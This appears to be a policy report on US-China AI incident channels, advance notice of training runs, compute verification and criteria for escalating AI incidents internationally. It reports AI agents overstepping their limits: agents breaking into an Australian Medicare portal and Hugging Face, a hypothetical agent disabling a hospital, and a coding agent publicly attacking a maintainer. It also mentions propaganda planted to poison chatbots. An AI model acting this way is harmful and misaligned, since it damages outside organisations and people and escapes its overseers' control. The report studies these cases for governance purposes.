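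Elmgren and Koh think the two governments were beginning to see similar dangers. The American developer Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to a limited group, and the Trump administration followed with an executive order to strengthen oversight of frontier models. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of technology escaping control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a real case of AI agents attacking an outside company.

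### One sentence from each government

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

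Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text says the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text says they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Both say the countries agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

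Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference does not matter while both governments mean all AI. But if a later text used the term in its older sense, a system far more capable than people, it would not cover an ordinary agent that broke into a network.

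The channel gives officials a way to call each other, but the published text does not require either government to notify the other of an incident it knows about. Berkowitz points out that the announcement does not specify which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what notices each side would send.

The table compares the announcements with the parts a notification rule needs. The last column lists suggestions from the institute's researchers, which neither government has adopted.

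| Part | Published by the two governments | Suggested by the institute's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", without a definition | A discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response |
| Offices | None named | The US State Department and China's foreign ministry, each with a technical agency |
| Deadline | None | No number of hours, but faster than existing hotlines |
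| Content | Not specified | Factual, technical information on a shared template |
| Role of companies | Not mentioned | Industry representatives in the working groups |
| Follow-up | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no stated link to incidents | Consultation and review after an incident |
| Confidentiality | Not mentioned | No detailed rule |
| Consequence of silence | None | None, since the channel would be voluntary |

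Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the subjects Bessent wants to discuss include protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In May he expected talks on keeping powerful models from such groups to begin within two months, but in late September he still described the subject as one for future discussions.

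### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, and that what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. An agreement to explore a mechanism is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel, although the wording is the newspaper's and neither government used it in September.

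Trump said afterwards that safeguards, at least minimal ones, were a positive thing. When reporters asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

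The next day Bessent said on American television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, so the public evidence for it is one official's account. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments also haven't explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

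Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The US and Chinese militaries could work on such scenarios in private. Delegates consulted by the UN's disarmament research institute in 2024 rated talks of this kind favorably.

The press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention the round of the AI dialogue due the same month. The presidents have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. A meeting there would be their fourth since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press report.

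### The naval talks and the unanswered telephones

The United States and China have had emergency channels since the 1990s. The channels have often failed when relations were at their worst, which is also when officials are most likely to misread an accident.

The oldest military arrangement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. It provides for annual meetings between officers of the two armed forces on safety at sea and in the air. The two sides can also create working groups or call special meetings on particular problems. Unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, the 1998 agreement has no rules of conduct for captains. The two defence ministries added rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in a non-binding memorandum in 2014 and 2015.

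On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting about the collision under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement until September, so the agreement did not help in the first hours.

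The hotlines did not help either. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision. A separate Defense Telephone Link has connected the two defence ministries since 2008, but a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

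China never formally suspended the telephone link, but in 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks, including the naval meetings, in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The naval meetings resumed only in April 2024. The Chinese delegation had also failed to appear for an online session of those meetings in December 2020, and each side blamed the other for a dispute over the agenda.

The two governments want different things from such contacts. American officials value a hotline most when relations are bad, while China has withdrawn from talks to show its displeasure. Chinese officials have also argued that the surest way to avoid collisions is for American forces to stay away from China's coast. That argument applies less well to AI incidents, because an agent could escape from a laboratory in either country and do damage in the other, so both governments would have reason to answer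 a call. Elmgren and Koh consider this shared risk the best protection against China demanding concessions in return for taking part, as it has done with earlier channels.

Both governments seem to accept that the existing lines are inadequate. In September they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

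### A standing dialogue on the naval model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has worked out the most detailed public proposal. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the naval agreement of 1998 as their model despite its interruptions. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of it. Theirs would have four functions:

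1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Appointed representatives of the two governments would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and non-military matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as a drone near a warship, to adapted versions of existing defence channels, including the naval talks and the telephone link.

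The order of the phases would matter a great deal. The OSCE's states spent years collecting cyber terms and gave up on common definitions, so waiting for agreement on terms could delay the other functions. Officials could start by notifying each other of a short list of obvious cases, such as an AI agent that has entered the network of a hospital or power company, and argue about the rest later.

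Elmgren's earlier post with Koh proposed a more modest, voluntary channel that would carry only technical information. Civilian agencies would run it and use it routinely so that it would work in an emergency. The State Department could lead for the US because it already runs the centre that exchanges missile launch notices with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has direct access to senior leaders.

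The larger proposal goes beyond sharing information. A review after an incident would invite each government to explain its company's mistake to a rival, and a military subgroup would involve the institutions whose contacts China has cut before. The larger body would also be useful, since definitions and reviews improve later warnings. It seems sensible to keep the incident line separate from the meetings, so that a government can cancel a meeting in protest without also cutting off the line. The September announcements allow for this because they list the dialogue and the channel separately.

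Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a mature system for companies to report incidents to the government. They would start on the channel anyway, because it will take time to negotiate and the risks are growing quickly. But if the channel opens before companies report reliably, a government that gets a call about an incident may say it knows of nothing because it hasn't been told, and the caller may think it is hiding something.

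### A hospital in Chengdu, a hospital in Ohio

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is training gets into a Chengdu hospital's network at three in the morning and disables the system that dispenses medicines. The staff switch to paper records and send new emergency patients to other hospitals. The hospital's technicians can see only that the commands come from a rented server in Singapore.

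A Chinese official must first decide whether the case qualifies. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The danger to life is clear, but a failure at one hospital may not need a large-scale response, and an official who waits for a second hospital to fail loses the hours when a call would be most useful. The definition would work better if it included any case where an agent is still active in a critical service, whatever the scale.

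The official also does not know who is behind the intrusion, which could be the work of a criminal, an American intelligence agency or a company's stray AI agent. Elmgren and Koh would leave attribution out of the channel and send clearly hostile, state-directed incidents elsewhere, but nobody can tell yet whether this is one of them. The official could still use the channel to ask whether any American developers recognise the addresses and the pattern of activity.

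If the State Department received the question, it could pass the addresses to CAISI, which would ask the developers. CAISI has agreements with the leading American companies to evaluate models before release, but these do not clearly oblige the companies to search their logs the same day, so much would depend on goodwill. The question would still be very useful, because a time and a list of addresses from Beijing would give every developer a reason to search immediately. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because another incident made it search its records.

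If a company recognised the activity, it could stop the run and tell the hospital which files the agent had changed. If no company did, Washington could report only that the companies it asked had found nothing, and Beijing might not believe it. A channel cannot remove that suspicion, but several years of answers on smaller matters might reduce it.

Suppose instead that an agent running on a model trained in Hangzhou disables a hospital in Ohio. Several of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so the person running the agent could be a criminal in Texas or Romania. In that case the developer would have no record of it, and the Chinese government could truthfully say that it knew nothing. The company whose servers the agent ran on would have the useful records, and it might be in a third country that has no part in the channel. Officials would need to ask where the agent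 is running as well as where the model was trained.

If the Chinese company was running the agent itself, it would have the logs. But China's rules on software vulnerabilities would stop the company from telling the hospital about any undisclosed flaw the agent had exploited. The Cyberspace Administration helped issue those rules, so if it also helped run the channel, it could settle in advance what its officers may pass on in an emergency.

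### What Washington and Beijing each want to avoid

The Trump administration wants to talk about AI incidents without agreeing to joint regulation. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more measured at the White House, saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

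Washington also sees China as a source of the danger. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Washington may therefore welcome warnings from Beijing but hesitate to send any that reveal what American models can do.

China's foreign ministry called the US-China dialogue an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reports. China can support both, since a bilateral channel does not compete with a UN process. But a separate arrangement between the two strongest AI powers could make it harder for China to present itself as the champion of the countries left out.

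Beijing's stronger reservation is its suspicion that measures presented as safety are meant to slow China down. American chip policy gives it grounds for this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent has said that China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. To a government trying to catch up, a proposal to delay training or restrict a model looks like a way to preserve the American lead.

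An incident channel is less open to that objection because it restrains nobody's research. Beijing would have more reason to resist if the dialogue turned to limits on development. The immediate danger is that the dispute over chips will disrupt the channel, as the dispute over Taiwan disrupted the naval talks. Keeping export controls out of the September proposal helped to get an agreement, but either government could still link them to the channel later.

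Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the summits will have succeeded if the agreements become working arrangements that reduce the need for presidents to step in. The channel could start with a small arrangement of this kind, in which each government names a duty office and the two offices exchange a test message every month. The messages would reveal nothing about anyone's models. If one went unanswered, officials would learn that the line had failed before a hospital needed it.

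## Proposals to declare large training runs

Some researchers want governments to notify each other before a company starts to train a very powerful model, much as the United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches. An incident channel, by contrast, is for reporting something that has already gone wrong. No two governments are known to have agreed to notify each other before training starts.

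The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on training above 10²⁶ operations and on the largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### From the 2023 workshop to a staged agreement

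In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on how to stop general-purpose AI models from destabilising relations between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures participants chose: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels showing where content came from, joint tests and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

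The list does not include advance notice of training. The proceedings suggest this is because states resist agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities. Companies can share safety research without showing how they make models more capable, but a training notice is mostly about capability.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California proposed something much more ambitious in November 2025. They believe that an AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building one and sketched how governments might get there in stages:

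1. The American and Chinese presidents issue a joint declaration. Their governments start to share information on AI developments and make limited declarations about chips.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year, and notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
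4. The full treaty takes effect and other countries join.

Two later stages cover safety research and, eventually, the safe development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

The final treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and data, and could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These rules amount to a permit system, and only the second stage resembles a launch notice.

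The connection between the stages could make governments less willing to accept the second one. A government that sent training notices would be helping to build the system that might later ban the training, and both Washington and Beijing are suspicious of proposals that could slow them down. The two governments could still adopt the second stage alone, since sending a notice does not commit anyone to the third.

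Research in 2026 has focused on limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Five include reports on the use of computing power, and four require an authority's approval before training. *The Closing Window* (2026) starts from the institute's treaty and examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. It also proposes a ban above a threshold, with large groups of chips moved into monitored data centres.

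A duty to declare training runs could also form part of a broader treaty. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine a framework convention, in which states first agree on general obligations and then add detailed protocols. Governments did this for the ozone layer, adopting a convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting harmful chemicals in 1987. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have achieved little, so they want the convention to include specific duties wherever states already agree. On that basis, contact points might go into the convention, while training notices would probably have to wait for a protocol.

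### One declared run, with numbers

The yearly reports in the second stage would describe the purpose and capabilities of important AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out weights and algorithms. Scher and colleagues do not specify what an advance notice would contain. The table shows a hypothetical notice for California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

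| Item | Example entry | What an outside observer could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and location | An American company, one data centre in Texas | The building, its cooling equipment and its power lines |
| Computing power | 3 × 10²⁶ operations on chips equal to 100,000 H100s | The approximate number of chips |
| Dates | 1 March to 5 April | That the site is drawing power, but not what for |
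| Safety tests | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Nothing, unless the developer gives testers access |
| Deployment | June at the earliest | The release, once it happens |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed, so an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁰ per second, cross the threshold after 12 days and finish the run in 35. With 10,000 chips, the run would take almost a year.

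Each H100 uses 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, so an observer would almost certainly detect this site. The observer could use the site's power supply to estimate the number of chips and the most they could compute in 35 days, but the estimate would be inaccurate if the site used newer chips, which do more work per watt.

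If the company declared a run of only 10²⁶ operations, the observer would see that the site could have done three times as many. The company could reply that the other chips were answering customers' questions, and a satellite image cannot show whether a chip is training a model or running one. The recipient of a missile launch notice can check it far more easily.

### Thresholds that go out of date

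Scher and colleagues base their limits on the number of operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. They would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. As a precedent for a numerical limit, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

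The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to a model's ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. A developer could train it in the same 12 days with 1,200 chips, at a site that might go unnoticed in satellite images. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about as many operations as two years of typical progress.

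According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold would therefore produce more and more notices about ordinary models, and it would miss small models that had become just as capable.

Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. In a simple exchange of notices, the two governments could adjust the threshold every year to keep the notices focused on the largest runs. But no adjustment would catch a small model trained with a new method that other governments did not know about. The draft treaty addresses this by restricting AI research, which seems far too burdensome for a system of notices.

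A model's abilities also grow after the declared run. Developers train it further on particular tasks, connect it to other software, or let it spend more computing power on each answer. The draft treaty covers further training and bans such runs above 10²³ operations. Writing better instructions for an existing model would not count as training, so the technical body would also keep retesting models to see what people had learned to make them do.

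A notice before deployment partly solves this problem and would probably help other governments more than a notice before training, because by then the developer has test results. If they showed that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, a foreign government could tell its hospitals and banks to update their systems before the release. A deployment notice would not cover a model that the developer never meant to release, such as the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

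### What a notice gives away

If a company declares the start date and size of a training run, its competitors can work out when to expect its next model. A rival government could also learn how far behind it is, and might respond by ordering a larger run of its own. Announcing a training run is less reassuring than announcing a missile launch, because a government that fears losing the AI race may find accurate information more alarming than rumours.

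Governments could keep the notices confidential, as members of the Hague Code do with missile launches. This would protect a company from its competitors but not from the rival government that receives the notice. The notices could instead be vaguer, as they are for submarine launches, and include, for example, only the fact that a run above 10²⁶ operations will begin within a month. The developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its full records, a short code that reveals nothing about them but would expose any later change. Officials would ask for the records only if a dispute arose.

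The location of a large data centre is the least sensitive item to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public information, so intelligence agencies probably know of many more.

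Military training runs would be harder to include because governments would probably want to exempt them, as they exempt military AI from most AI rules. A notice system without military runs would still cover the companies that train most leading models, but it would do little to ease suspicions about secret government projects.

### False declarations and checks on chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate, that developers have reported every relevant run, or that they have not split runs to stay below the threshold.

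Auditors could check a declared run by repeating part of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An auditor could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on trusted chips with the same data, and see whether the result matches the following copy closely enough. The developer would have to let the auditor handle valuable model copies and data, perhaps inside the developer's own building. A successful audit would show that the declared run was genuine, but the developer could still have trained another model elsewhere.

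Finding undeclared runs depends on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor known data centres and track new chips, because few companies can make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds are lowered. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies or unknown owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

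A register of chips would be easier to check than a register of training runs, because inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. But smuggled chips would be much harder to find than a satellite missing from the UN register.

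Chips could eventually report their own location or use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing versions able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. A year later, they knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors would need access to the buildings that house the chips.

Governments could begin with runs they might be able to detect. In 1963 the nuclear powers that banned tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. An agreement on training notices could similarly start with runs at sites of more than 10,000 H100s. A smaller site would need at least about four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so exempting such sites would not matter much at first, but it would matter more each year as training became more efficient.

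### What governments have said

The United States and China have not publicly proposed giving notice of large training runs. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The report of his speech mentions prompt warnings about serious incidents but not notice of training runs. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no verification.

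Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Training notices, like incident notices, would first need domestic reporting rules, and the United States has had no general federal requirement to report large runs since Trump revoked the 2023 order.

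Other governments have come somewhat closer to the idea. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed a call for control of frontier models (The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 2026). They want governments to report serious incidents to one another, and the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a body would need test results as well as counts of training operations.

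The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The EU already receives notifications about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and could offer to exchange these with the other signatories, though few of those would have any notifications to share in return.

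## One AI incident under every rule: what the cases share and where they differ

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending. OpenAI told Australia in September, four weeks after its security team recorded the breach. No rule clearly entitled Australia to an earlier warning. The table applies the older arrangements and the newer AI rules to this incident, assuming governments had already adapted the older ones to AI.

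| Rule | Would it require notice? | From whom, to whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space: consultation under Article IX | Probably not in June; yes for a similar test after the July attack on Hugging Face | United States to the states at risk | Before the test |
| Space: harmful interference in radio law | No, the portal kept working | – | – |
| Nuclear: early notification | Doubtful, since Washington would judge whether the breach mattered to Australia | United States to Australia and a central body | "Forthwith" |
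| Health: four questions | Yes, on two of them | United States to a central body | 24 hours after assessment |
| Military: missile launch notice | No, OpenAI had planned research and not an intrusion | – | – |
| Military: Vienna Document questions | Only if Australia asked | United States to Australia | 48 hours after the question |
| Biology: yearly return | Yes, as an unusual event | United States to all parties | 15 April 2027 |
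| Cyber: contact points | No, but an official could choose to call | United States to Australia | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not, without serious harm | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | Five days |
| California's SB 53 | No, nobody was hurt and the model is not known to have deceived OpenAI | – | – |
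| US-China channel, with China in Australia's place | Unclear, because nobody has defined an incident | United States to China | No deadline |

### Why most of the triggers miss the breach

The health rule is the only one that would clearly have required a prompt warning. It requires one when the answer to at least two of its questions is yes, however small the damage. Cyprus Mail reported that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so officials could hardly have called it expected. The agent had also already acted on a computer abroad.

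Rules that depend on harm would mostly have failed, and early assessments can understate harm. Deputy Prime Minister Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says agents had used an exposed access key at one of the three bodies. An official applying a severity threshold that week would have relied on wrong facts.

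The EU Code might have given OpenAI five days to report the incident, although the company could have argued that the Code did not cover a model it never put on the European market. The report would have gone to the EU, which had no duty to tell the Australian government.

Whether the Medicare breach would trigger an alert through the US-China channel depends on whose description of the trigger the governments adopt. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A breach of a statistics portal would probably not qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover the breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings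 Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would exclude it.

### Ninety-two days

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Nobody noticed it for about the first 54 days, and OpenAI then took about 29 days to send its email. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, whose AI Safety Institute also learned of the breach only at the end of that period.

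A 24-hour deadline counted from discovery would have saved about four weeks. A staffed contact point might have saved most of the last nine days, since Information Age reports that almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the email. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or Services Australia, could have shortened the first 54 days.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require such monitoring. Developers would have to watch models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. As reported, the proposal doesn't specify whom a developer should tell.

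### Eight questions for raising an international alarm

The most systematic attempt to write a trigger for AI incidents dates from April 2026, two months before the Medicare breach. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, reviewed European and Californian law and the incident rules of other fields, such as health, nuclear safety, finance and aviation. They collected 27 possible criteria and kept eight, based on whether each mattered to the decision, had a precedent and could work with the information people actually have. An assessor takes them in order:

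1. Was AI a causal factor? If this is uncertain, the incident stays in the process while someone checks.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen dangerous weights without confirmed containment, or can the developer no longer be sure of stopping its system? Any yes leads to immediate escalation.
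4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar ways of using AI and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has any type of harm reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale? If so, the incident escalates.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? If so, the incident escalates.
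7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, the incident escalates.
8. Was there a near miss that would have been severe, with a flaw that other systems could share? This produces an alert.

Escalation means mobilising an international response. An alert only passes on information or offers help. Everything else needs no international action.

### Ten incidents and their results

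Gomez and colleagues then applied the draft criteria to ten incidents and varied the details of each to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Result | What shaped the result or made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed spies used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | AI's role was well documented |
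| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | The harm came from thousands of separate users |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Researchers reported it before any known abuse |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | There was no single event |
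| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | No action | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | No action | AI had flagged the danger and did not cause it |
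| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate | Investigators had to link several incidents |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33 per cent of the time in an audit |

The criteria worked best for separate, severe events with a traceable AI system, such as the espionage campaign, and less well for harm that builds up across many users. The severity scale mainly measures tangible damage, so neither the Grok images nor the chatbot cases reached its top two levels in any category. The scale also does not adjust for child victims.

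### Four ways to miss an incident

In their longer paper Gomez and colleagues describe three design patterns that can leave serious incidents undetected, and a shorter version adds a fourth.

If a rule requires proof of harm before an incident must be reported, as SB 53 and the EU AI Act largely do, the theft of a model's weights may go unreported until the harm is irreversible.

Many small failures can add up to a serious one. The EU's financial rules require banks to check every month whether minor computer incidents with the same apparent cause together amount to a major one over six months. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a comparable rule.

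Some reporting duties depend on legal terms that nobody can test quickly. The AI Act, for example, counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer on a night shift cannot tell from a server log whether such a breach has occurred. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for these terms.

**Expecting every harm to be an event.** Rules written for accidents miss continuing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots.

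Several of these problems stem from what Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry. Developers usually see a hazard first but have the least reason to report it, while the people who could judge the harm do not see what caused it. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for mandatory reporting. But a duty on developers would not have been enough in the case of the Russian influence campaign, because their systems gave no sign of it. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it.

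### What ten chosen incidents can show

One clear failure in a walkthrough is enough to justify changing a rule's wording, but a walkthrough cannot show how often the rule would fail. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different types and awkward cases, so five escalations out of ten do not mean that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The test also cannot measure false alarms, because that would require a large sample of ordinary incidents.

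The assessors had designed the criteria themselves and worked mostly from public accounts, without the time pressure or missing facts of a real emergency. They acknowledge that others might judge some steps differently, and suggest exercises with several groups of assessors. Inconsistencies in their own paper show why that would help. In one place it says the Grok case passed the severity threshold once they added the harm together, and in another that the case did not reach that level in any category. The paper also proposes no military exclusion, yet the assessors discarded the Israeli case for being military. The test used draft criteria, which may explain the difference.

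The Medicare breach is a fairer test because nobody could have written the criteria with it in mind. AI plainly caused it, and none of the immediate triggers applies because the run had ended long before August. Taken alone, the breach did little damage, affected one country and was not spreading. It would probably lead to no action, or to an alert if the assessor thought a hostile group could have done severe harm through the same weakness. But OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, an American company, within weeks of the Medicare breach. If the assessor treats the two intrusions as one pattern, harm has occurred in two countries and the case escalates.

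The result therefore depends on whether somebody connects the two, and in August only OpenAI had the records to do so.

### Disasters, detectors and neutral offices

The older arrangements differ in what prompted them and in how well they have lasted.

| Arrangement | Created after a disaster? | Can others detect the event? | Neutral recipient? | Does reporting cost the sender? | Did it survive a crisis between the parties? |
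|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation in space | No, after a disputed experiment | Launches and debris, but often not plans | No | Delay and questions | Unused |
| Radio frequency filings | No | Yes | ITU | No, filing earns priority | Partly; Russia has disrupted European satellites |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, Chernobyl | Usually | IAEA | Embarrassment | Doubtful; no Russian notice in 2017 or 2019 |
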